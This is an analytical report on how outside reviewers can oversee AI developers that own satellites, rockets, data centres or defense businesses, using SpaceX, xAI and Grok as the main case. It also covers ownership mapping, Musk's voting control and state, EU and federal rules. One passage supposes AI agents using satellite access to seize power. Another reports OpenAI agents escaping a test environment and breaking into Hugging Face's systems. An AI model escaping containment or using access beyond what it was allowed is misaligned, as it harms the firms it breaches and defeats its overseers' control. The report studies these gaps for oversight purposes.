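# Oversight of frontier AI developers that own physical infrastructure and defense businesses

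## AI developers that own satellites, rockets, robots or defense businesses

SpaceX is an American company that builds rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. Since acquiring the AI company xAI in February 2026, it has also trained Grok, a family of large AI models. SpaceX reported in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, that it had launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide in each year since 2023. Its roughly 9,600 Starlink satellites made up about three quarters of all active maneuverable satellites. It also runs Starshield, a satellite network for US government and national security uses, and holds a Space Force contract of nearly $2.3 billion for another communication satellite network, according to Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*.

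The Pentagon also buys the AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that on August 31, 2026 the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, which is open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The U.S. Department of War named the supplier as "Starshield AI" in *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*. Starshield is also the brand of the military satellites.

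Investors saw SpaceX's merger with xAI as a sales pitch. In Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, the PitchBook analyst Ali Javaheri argued that launch, broadband, defense work and AI now reinforce one another. Combining these businesses also affects outside oversight, because it changes who else can see what the company does and who can stop it.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. That level rises as models improve, and companies have some freedom to define the term so that it includes them. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, defines a frontier model as a "leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok".

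An integrated developer is a frontier developer that also owns physical infrastructure (launch, satellites, robots, large data centers) or a defense business. SpaceX meets this definition in several ways, but not through robots. Tesla, the car company that Elon Musk also runs, develops the humanoid robots. *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in December that the two companies will not merge. They do cooperate on Terafab, a chip-making project, and Macrohard, a platform of AI agents for computer work.

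The category's boundaries are unclear. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed up in July 2025 to develop AI for the Pentagon (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). This section counts a division that exists to serve armed forces as a defense business, but not a single contract to supply a chatbot. Google would still fall into the category because it owns data centers. But a developer that owns only data centers presents a much milder version of the problem than one that also owns rockets and runs an army's communications.

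An outside reviewer is anyone independent of the company who examines it: an auditor, a specialist who tests AI models, a regulator, an inspector general (the watchdog inside a government agency) or a legislative committee. An oversight gap is a decision or system that can cause serious harm and that no outside reviewer has both the right and the practical means to examine. For example, a legislator may have the right to ask about a satellite network but no engineer who can understand the answer, and an AI testing firm with capable engineers may not be allowed into the building.

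### Misuse, takeover and lack of accountability

Misuse is harm that customers, intruders or the owners themselves do with AI or infrastructure that is working as built. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of people, are one example. SpaceX expects legal costs of hundreds of millions of dollars from a group of lawsuits and investigations that includes allegations about deepfakes, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that third parties have used such technology improperly, and that it may have no insight into or control over what they do.

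Takeover means the seizure of lasting, unaccountable power, either by a small group using AI or by AI systems themselves. Nobody has done this. In a hypothetical case, a few executives control the satellites an army uses to communicate, and AI agents do the work of the engineers who would once have had to carry out an order to switch the service off. The executives demand a political concession. No engineer can refuse or leak the plan, because none is involved, and the government cannot buy the service elsewhere. Alternatively, the agents could use the same access for their own ends, without orders. Most of this is speculative, but the government's lack of an alternative supplier is close to reality. Novelly reported that it has no replacement for SpaceX for critical military and space missions and probably will not have one for years.

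Lack of accountability is the easiest of the three to document. In October 2026 Ukraine lost part of its Starshield service. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Musk on November 20 that committee staff had asked for a briefing multiple times and had received no substantive response. He asked what SpaceX had changed, why, and whether it had acted on its own or at the direction of a US official. The letter gives only one side's account, and someone at the Pentagon may well have known the answers. But Himes did not, and as a member of the minority party he had no power to compel SpaceX to provide them.

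### How ownership could weaken outside checks

A developer that only sells software cannot do much in the physical world by itself. It rents computers from one firm and reaches its customers over other companies' networks. Its model can steer a satellite or a drone only if the owner agrees, and often a government agency has to agree too. Each of these parties can refuse, ask questions, or keep records that an investigator can obtain later. None of them was appointed to inspect for safety, and most are motivated by money, but they are independent of the developer and it needs their cooperation.

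The argument to test is that ownership removes some of those parties, widens what a model can affect, and brings in secrecy rules that governments wrote for weapons and spacecraft.

Computing power is the clearest example of how ownership removes outside parties that could check a developer. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. As the supplier, SpaceX could in principle set conditions or notice unusual activity. For Grok, SpaceX is its own supplier, so no outside company has that role. SpaceX presents this as a strength and told investors that owning the computers "eliminates external bottlenecks", but the bottlenecks engineers encounter are quite often also opportunities for review.

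When an AI developer owns its infrastructure, less outside scrutiny may be lost than it seems, because a supplier that earns $1.25 billion a month from a customer has little reason to ask awkward questions. SpaceX also remains far from self-sufficient. It buys processors from other firms, works with about 30 mobile operators to reach ordinary phones, and needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission and its foreign counterparts to use radio spectrum.

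A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon better illustrates what separate companies contribute. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any use it deemed lawful. When the two could not agree, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. The Pentagon already had Google's models and added OpenAI's and SpaceX's within days of the ruling, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon, but it did produce a public argument over terms and a court record. If an integrated developer's AI staff objected to a project run by its defense staff, they would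 argue internally, and outsiders might never learn of it.

The second change, in what a model can affect, is harder to establish because common ownership makes a connection possible but does not show that one exists. SpaceX could link Grok to its satellites, factories or launch sites through an internal decision, without having to persuade another company, but a reviewer would have to check whether it has done so. The systems it could link include the Starlink satellites, which made more than 1,000 automated maneuvers a day in 2025 to avoid collisions. A fault or hostile instruction in a system like that could cause a collision, which is a different kind of harm from a bad answer in a chat window.

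SpaceX expects to start launching satellites that carry AI processors as early as 2028, with Starlink linking them to users on the ground. The network could grow to a million satellites, but Mogensen pointed out in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, when the merger took place, that SpaceX had offered few details and had not yet demonstrated that its Starship rocket could launch them. SpaceX has warned investors that it may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts and other customers, partly to reach its goals for computing in orbit, so its decisions about how fast to expand its AI business can affect others' access to space.

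Secrecy rules can also complicate outside audits. Two sets of US export rules cover much of what SpaceX makes. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defense articles, including many rockets and satellites, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. The company needs government permission before it shares controlled technology with foreign persons, including its own employees. The same rule applies to sharing it with a British engineer on an audit firm's team. Some contracts also require a facility clearance, which is government approval for a company site to hold classified information.

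These rules exist for good reasons, since a rocket that can reach orbit has a lot in common with a long-range missile. They were not meant to limit oversight of AI, but they can do so when the same records cover both AI and rocketry. If SpaceX engineers put rocket designs into Grok, the session logs are both evidence of how the model behaves and controlled technical data. A reviewer who only wants to study the model's behavior may have no lawful way to read them. Software-only developers do not usually own a launch business, but they face some of the same difficulty when they take on classified work, so the difference is one of degree.

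### How ownership could help oversight

Space and defense firms face more government inspection than most software companies, which is the main reason to doubt the argument above. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from US federal agencies. This work subjects the company to federal procurement rules on accounting, cybersecurity and ethics, and to audits that can lead to repayments or penalties. A serious breach can lead to debarment, a ban on government contracts. Agencies can also end a contract at their own convenience. In addition, SpaceX needs environmental permits for its launch sites and data centers, and Treasury Department authorization to operate in some countries under sanctions. A company that sells only chatbot subscriptions deals with few of these officials and has less to lose if it displeases them.

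Common ownership can also make it clearer who is responsible. When separate firms train a model, host it and connect it to a machine, each can blame the others, but an integrated developer has no other firm to blame. It also has more assets within reach of a court. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over alleged violations by the social network X, which SpaceX did not yet own. SpaceX presents the episode to investors as a hazard of arbitrary foreign law. It can also be read as a court acting against the part of a group of businesses that it could reach, and the link between X and Starlink is much easier to justify now that they belong to the same company.

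Disclosure also improved, at least for a while. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the filing one of the most significant views yet into the legal issues around a frontier AI platform. The information became public because SpaceX, a rocket company, wanted to sell shares. But a prospectus is the company's own account of risks to investors, so it can describe a danger to everyone else in one line if the expected cost to shareholders is small.

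The claim about security is plausible but has less support. A firm that already guards classified programs could use its trained staff, secure buildings and security habits to protect its AI models. Grok received the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 authorization, the highest for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data, but OpenAI obtained the same authorization for ChatGPT without owning a rocket business.

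The case for integration has two weaknesses. First, the existing inspections mostly examine things other than AI, such as whether the government paid a fair price, whether a launch site harms wetlands, or whether a foreign national saw a drawing. A company can pass all of them without anyone testing what its model will do. Second, the government depends on these companies as well as the reverse. SpaceX carried out nearly 94% of US orbital launches in 2025, by figures that Novelly cites, and when Democrats promised investigations after the November 2026 elections, Musk wrote that he was happy to cancel any contract the government did not want. Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reported that the two argued over price even during a war. Debarment is a weaker threat when the agency that would impose it has no other way to launch its satellites.

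That balance may shift. The Pentagon has signed a conditional $150 million loan commitment with Rocket Lab, which competes with SpaceX in launch, and an industry representative told Novelly that rival satellite networks such as Amazon Leo are a year or two from operation. Congress also controls funding, and Himes told Musk that he would find it difficult to keep supporting funds for SpaceX's government-owned satellite systems until his questions were answered.

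### What a reviewer asks for

An outside reviewer normally wants documents, interviews with staff, access to the model, and logs. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. Documents record what the company decided or intended, and staff can explain what happened, including what nobody wrote down. With access to the model, a reviewer can run tests without relying on the company's description of the results. Logs, which automatically record who did what and when, are the hardest to alter afterwards, provided the reviewer gets them complete.

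To answer the questions about Ukraine, a reviewer would need the Starshield contract and any order to change the service, and would need to interview the engineers who made the change and the manager who approved it. Network logs would show which areas lost service, when, and under whose account. Access to a model would matter only if an AI system had helped to make or carry out the decision, which the logs should show. This is all ordinary evidence, but the reviewer might need a security clearance to read the contract, US nationality or an export license to read the logs, and some power to make the company reply.

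A review of an integrated developer can start by establishing what the company owns and who controls it. Reviewers can then compare the outside review that laws and commitments require with what a full audit needs, and check how much of the rest is blocked by export controls and classification. Next, they can assess misuse through military contracts, the power to cut off customers, and the risk of takeover. Finally, they can find out who is accountable for harm and choose remedies for the remaining gaps.

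## Mapping what the company owns and who controls it

A reviewer who wants records has to ask the legal entity that holds them, and a reviewer who wants a decision changed has to find someone with the power to change it. Both need a map of ownership, which takes four steps to draw:

1. List the assets that matter, such as models, data centers, satellites, launch sites and robots, and put beside each the legal entity that owns or runs it.
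2. Trace the votes upward from each entity to the people who can elect and remove its directors.
3. List the other companies that the same people own or run, with any shared projects, staff or shareholdings.
4. Take a few specific decisions and work out who could stop each one.

For SpaceX, most of the material is in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets.

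### Assets and legal entities

The parent company is Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. On March 28, 2025, the AI developer xAI bought X Holdings Corp., which owned the social network X. SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion.

Because Musk controlled SpaceX, X and xAI, accounting rules treat both purchases as transfers within one group. SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts to include X and xAI. Its 2025 accounts show an AI segment that lost $6.4 billion, although SpaceX did not own an AI developer that year. Anyone investigating what Grok did in 2025 needs to consult the records and managers of the old X.AI Holdings Corp., whose successor is X.AI Holdings LLC.

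Cursor (legally Anysphere, Inc.), a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding tool, joined the group more gradually. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply it with computing power and work with it on AI models, and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX had decided not to buy, it would have had to pay $10 billion in fees. The purchase had gone ahead by the fall, when Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed it among the reasons that AI revenue had overtaken Starlink's.

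A list of subsidiaries from May would have left out Cursor, even though SpaceX already supplied its computers and had set a price for buying the whole company. A reviewer should therefore list purchase options and large supply contracts as well as subsidiaries. Cursor's user data also matters, because SpaceX told investors that it expected to train its models on it, including users' prompts and software design decisions.

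The main data centers are Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II, which has sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. Together they provide about one gigawatt of computing power. SpaceX runs them but may not hold legal title to everything inside. Its $9.1 billion of "other financings" in March 2026 included deals to sell AI equipment and lease it back, which accountants record as loans. SpaceX also rents part of its AI computing from outside cloud companies, so Grok has some outside suppliers that could keep records or refuse service.

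SpaceX reports its business in three segments. The AI segment takes most of the investment.

| Segment | Main contents | Revenue, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Falcon and Starship rockets, Dragon spacecraft | $4.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Connectivity | Starlink, Starshield, satellite service to phones | $11.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
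| AI | Grok, X, data centers | $3.2 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and took 61% of its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is more than it spent on AI in all of 2025. Most of the new spending goes into data centers and chips, while the oldest government inspections of SpaceX concern rockets and radio spectrum.

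### Counting Musk's votes

SpaceX has dual-class shares. Its Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. This structure can let a founder control a company without owning most of it.

SpaceX closed its share offering on June 15, 2026, having sold 638,888,888 Class A shares. It received about $85.7 billion after underwriting discounts and expenses. Using the share counts in its June prospectus and that final number of shares sold, Musk's voting share works out as follows:

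- Musk's votes: 849,494,440 + (10 × 5,219,053,075) = 53,040,025,190
- All votes: 7,463,530,243 + (10 × 5,695,668,265) = 64,420,212,893
- Musk's share: 82.3%

He has that share of the votes while owning about 46% of the shares. Investors in the offering received just under 1% of the votes.

Reports have also put Musk's share at 79% and at 85.1%. Much of the disagreement can come from which shares and options people count. His Class B holding includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but will own outright only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. He also has options to acquire another 350 million Class B shares, which he can't vote until he exercises the options.

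| What the calculation counts | Musk's votes | All votes | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offering, without restricted shares | 40.0 billion | 50.8 billion | 78.8% |
| After the offering, with restricted shares | 53.0 billion | 64.4 billion | 82.3% |
| Before the offering, with restricted shares and options | 56.5 billion | 67.3 billion | 84.0% |
| October 2026, if Musk's holding had not changed | 53.0 billion | 61.6 billion | 86.1% |

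Judging from the arithmetic, the 79% figure probably leaves out the restricted shares. That makes it the wrong figure for a reviewer to use, because Musk can already vote those shares. None of the June counts produces 85.1%, which may come from a count on another date.

The October row uses the totals in SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The number of Class B shares had fallen by about 361 million since June, to 5.33 billion. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so the most likely explanation is that early investors or employees converted theirs. If so, Musk's share of the votes rose to about 86% without his buying any shares. If he had converted and sold all 361 million himself, he would still have had about 80% of the votes.

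Under the same conversion rule, Musk could sell most of his shares and keep control of the board. In June, other people held about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that, or about 3.6% of all SpaceX shares, to have a majority of the class, which elects most of the directors. He would no longer have a majority of the total votes, so other shareholders could choose the remaining directors.

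### What those votes control

Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the other seats. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can currently choose the entire board.

SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder has over half the votes. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its requirements for a majority of independent directors and for independent committees to set executive pay and choose board candidates. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of these exemptions. It must still have an audit committee whose members are all independent directors. That committee is the natural first contact for an outside reviewer, but its main job is to oversee the accounts. Musk also has enough votes to decide whether its members stay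 on the board.

Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, as chairman or from the board, whereas at most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive. Musk held 91.6% of the Class B shares after the offering, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent. A director who objected to a decision could vote against it, resign or speak publicly, but could not organize a majority to replace Musk.

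Shareholders have little scope to sue. To sue directors on the company's behalf, an investor or group must own 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. SpaceX's bylaws also require most shareholder disputes to go to a Texas business court, or in some cases to arbitration, and bar class actions and jury trials. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX concedes that its attempt to keep federal securities claims out of federal court is untested.

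Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote is about as hard. Its sponsors must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Musk holds more than 80%, so no group can reach 67% without asking him. A pension fund that wanted a vote on AI safety testing would first need tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares, and the proposal would then need Musk's votes to pass.

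These rules bind people acting as shareholders but do not prevent a regulator, a legislature or an injured member of the public from acting. A reviewer looking for someone who can stop a decision will therefore mostly have to look outside the company.

Different outsiders can constrain different SpaceX decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse a launch license, and the Federal Communications Commission can refuse radio spectrum. SpaceX owed lenders $29.1 billion in March 2026, and they restrict its dividends and can demand early repayment if it breaks its loan terms. A chip supplier could decline to sell to it. None of them is responsible for deciding whether SpaceX should train a more capable model or connect Grok to its satellites. Inside the company, Musk can make either decision over any objection.

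### Tesla and Musk's other companies

SpaceX lists Tesla, the brain-implant company Neuralink, and the tunneling firm The Boring Company among Musk's other ventures. SpaceX's charter lets him compete with SpaceX and take business opportunities to his other companies. SpaceX presents this as a risk to shareholders, but it also affects oversight. If Musk placed a sensitive AI project in another of his companies, an audit limited to SpaceX would not cover it.

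Tesla has the most connections to SpaceX. In January 2026, it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI, shortly before the merger turned xAI holdings into SpaceX shares. At the merger's valuation, that investment would be about 0.16% of the combined company, too little to give Tesla any influence.

The joint projects matter more. Terafab, the chip-making project, has a long-term goal of producing enough processors each year to use a terawatt of power, roughly a thousand times the capacity of the two Colossus sites. Intel joined in April 2026, but SpaceX warned in June that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay and that it might never sign final agreements with them. Macrohard, the platform of AI agents for computer work, was at a similarly early stage. SpaceX and Tesla had not settled the financial terms, the length of the collaboration or who would own the intellectual property.

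If a Macrohard agent caused harm, either company might hold the logs, and each could say the other was responsible for the system. So a reviewer should first ask for the agreement that assigns the work, then for the work itself.

Tesla also owns the humanoid robot Optimus. A full merger would have put Optimus, Grok and the satellites under one board. Because the companies are still separate, the map needs to show who trains the AI that controls the robots, whose computers it runs on, and who can update it. If the answer to any of these is SpaceX, it has some control over robots it does not own.

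The two companies also share people. The Korea Times' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026) describes years of shared technology, talent and infrastructure. SpaceX acknowledges that some of its directors and key employees also work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. An interviewer should ask which company a person was working for when a decision was made, and which company's email account they used.

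### How other AI companies compare

Other large AI developers have some of the same kinds of holdings. The table covers the main ones and leaves out small investments. It uses Alibaba as an example of the large Chinese technology groups.

| Company | AI models | Satellites or launch | Robots | Defense work | Voting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok | Both, at the largest scale in the world | None; Tesla develops Optimus | Starshield, military launches, Grok for the Pentagon | Musk, with over 80% |
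| Alphabet | Gemini | No network; plans test satellites carrying AI chips | AI models for robots; Waymo driverless cars | AI and cloud services | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half between them |
| Amazon | Nova | Leo satellite network; buys launches | Large fleet of warehouse robots | Cloud services for military and intelligence agencies | One vote per share; no majority holder |
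| Microsoft | Its own models; large stake in OpenAI | None | No major robot business | Cloud services and software | One vote per share; no majority holder |
| Meta | Llama and its successors | None | Research | AI models; military headsets with the arms maker Anduril | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| OpenAI | GPT | None | Research | AI models for the Pentagon | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board, under a 2025 restructuring |
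| Alibaba | Qwen | No major network | Research | US officials allege that it helps China's military; it denies this | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors |

Only SpaceX combines a frontier model with its own rockets. Amazon has the most similar physical assets but no controlling shareholder, while Meta, the closest in one-person control, has no satellites. Founder control and defense work are both common among AI developers, but SpaceX differs by combining them with infrastructure that governments cannot easily replace.

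### Dispersed ownership and the failed Tesla merger

The table raises the question of whether having many owners makes a company easier to oversee or only slower to act. The two mergers that Musk favored in 2026 allow a rough comparison. The merger of SpaceX and xAI, both of which he controlled, went through. The other involved Tesla, where he held only about a fifth of the stock. Each company in that proposed merger formed a special committee of directors in October to negotiate, and on December 7 they announced that they had failed to agree on terms, including valuation.

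Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told Reuters in a report carried by The Korea Times that Tesla's committee could reject the deal because Musk no longer has a controlling stake there. Musk supported the merger in public but stayed out of the talks because of his conflict of interest. *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger* (Gerut, 2026) quotes him calling the arrangement "an odd kabuki dance". It also worked as a check, since directors who did not answer to a majority owner turned down a deal that Musk wanted.

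But they were protecting Tesla's shareholders from a bad price. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the committee considered whether one person should control robots, satellites and a frontier model. It might well have agreed to better terms, and Luria himself thought the refusal could be a negotiating tactic. The comparison with xAI is also loose, since Tesla was public and far larger.

Tesla's shares fell 12% after the refusal was announced, although part of that drop probably reversed earlier gains from hopes of a merger. A board facing that kind of loss needs a strong reason to refuse, and public safety may not count as one if it does not affect the share price.

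In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a public mission and full legal control of the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The board's legal control was not enough to make its decision last, so a reviewer should ask both who has the right to refuse and what would happen after a refusal.

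On this evidence, dispersed ownership improves oversight of dealings between a company and its most powerful shareholder. It also creates more records, because committees take minutes, hire advisers and have to justify their decisions. There is much less reason to expect dispersed ownership to make AI safer. Microsoft and Amazon have no majority owner, but their shareholders still mostly want growth. Committees can also delay decisions, which can be harmful when, for example, a company needs to shut down a faulty system quickly.

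### Common errors in the map

The map should include the owner's separate businesses as well as the listed company, because they are easy to overlook. A search of SpaceX's subsidiaries would find no humanoid robots, and a search of Amazon's would miss the rocket company Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns separately.

Another mistake is to treat a brand as a legal entity. The Starshield name now covers both the military satellites and the Pentagon's version of Grok. SpaceX's June prospectus, however, called its government version of Grok "xAI Gov". The satellites belong to the Connectivity segment and Grok to the AI segment, which SpaceX has since renamed Super Intelligence. A request for "Starshield records" could go to the satellite staff and never reach the people who run the model. It is safer to ask for the contract number and the legal name of the company that signed.

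Public accounts can also mislead, even when accurate. SpaceX records no revenue in its Space segment when it launches its own satellites. In 2025, only 43 of its 165 Falcon launches were for customers, and about 86% of the mass it put into orbit was its own. Ranking the segments by revenue would therefore badly understate how much the rest of the company depends on the rockets.

Classified work is harder to locate because SpaceX includes Starshield in Connectivity revenue without reporting it separately. Consumer subscribers accounted for over 60% of that segment's revenue in 2025. The remainder, less than $4.6 billion, came from businesses, mobile operators and governments, and includes Starshield's revenue. Military sales are no easier to identify in the AI segment's accounts, because SpaceX did not disclose its customers' industries, according to EconoTimes.

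A reviewer without a security clearance may be unable to learn more about Starshield, but can still include it on the map and list its business segment, the agencies known to pay for it and what information is missing. If the map omitted Starshield, a later reader could mistake the publicly known part of SpaceX for the whole company.

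## Comparing required outside review with what a full audit needs

Outsiders who want to examine a frontier developer's AI must rely on a mix of laws and promises. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. A European Union law lets a regulator demand access to a model. In Washington, the companies have made voluntary promises that go further on outside auditors than the state laws do, but these promises carry no penalties of their own.

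| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers it | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Six companies, including SpaceX | Training and deploying frontier models | A committee of the company's board | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A new model, a critical incident, a regular summary of internal risks | The public, with redactions; the state's emergency services office | Up to $1 million per violation |
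| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | Much the same companies | A new model or a safety incident | The public, with redactions; an office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | Release in the EU or a serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
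| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign, including xAI | Agreed tests, often before release | CAISI and the developer | None |
| Federal testing framework | Developers of "covered frontier models" | A planned release | Federal agencies | None published |

### The Accord and its deadlines

Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) on September 29, 2026, along with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Amazon, whose physical assets are the most similar to SpaceX's, is not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that each company should set up:

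- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

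The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit.

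Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the pact "morally binding". The pact's text also leaves the auditor's job largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it does not explain who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules on who may do it, but the omission still matters because one company could hire a team of specialists for a year, another could buy a short review of its paperwork, and both would have kept the promise.

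It is also unclear whether the promise binds all of SpaceX or only xAI, its AI subsidiary. Reports from September list xAI as the signatory, while the December deadlines name SpaceX. If the promise binds only xAI, an auditor may have no right to examine Starlink. Even if it binds the whole company, it is about frontier models. Under one clause, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That would cover Grok breaking into a satellite control system, but probably not SpaceX deliberately connecting Grok to one.

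### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. SpaceX almost certainly falls under it. The company's 2025 revenue was about $18.7 billion, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released that year, took several times the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. It must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security if it keeps the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. This requirement is the most useful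 one for SpaceX, because much of the risk could come from systems it never sells.

The law's definitions narrow its scope considerably. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model has to contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. If SpaceX let Grok plan satellite maneuvers and a mistake by Grok destroyed more than $1 billion worth of spacecraft, this would probably not count, because the model would not have committed a crime or evaded its developer's control. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which covers much of what the Pentagon might do with Grok.

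Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) noted in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. The law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

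New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

The fines are small for SpaceX, whose capital spending on AI averaged roughly $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public lawsuit by California's attorney general would probably worry the company more.

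### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to run them, and request access to a model, including its source code. The maximum fine would be about $560 million, based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, have further duties. They must test these models for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, which can include a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. In 2025, xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter calls for independent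 outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

The Act excludes AI systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The public version of Grok is not exclusively for those purposes, so the Act covers it even though the Pentagon uses a related version. But a system that SpaceX built only for Starshield's military customers would be excluded.

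The EU's rules for high-risk AI could eventually cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and perhaps parts of Starlink's European service. In 2026, EU institutions agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Federal testing and proposed laws

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, works through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI can test models before release, sometimes with their safeguards removed, and can work in classified settings, so it is the outside reviewer best placed to examine a government version of Grok. But CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation, and the public sees only what the government publishes.

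A separate federal framework is harder to assess. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on access to powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the order gives agencies a 30-day review window, after the industry resisted the 90 days in an earlier draft. Administration officials met the large AI companies in August to settle how this would work. The government has kept the resulting framework private, and smaller developers have complained (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

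There can be good reasons to hide test questions, because a company could train its model to pass them. Those reasons do not apply to the list of companies covered or to whether a model used only inside a company counts. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether SpaceX has complied.

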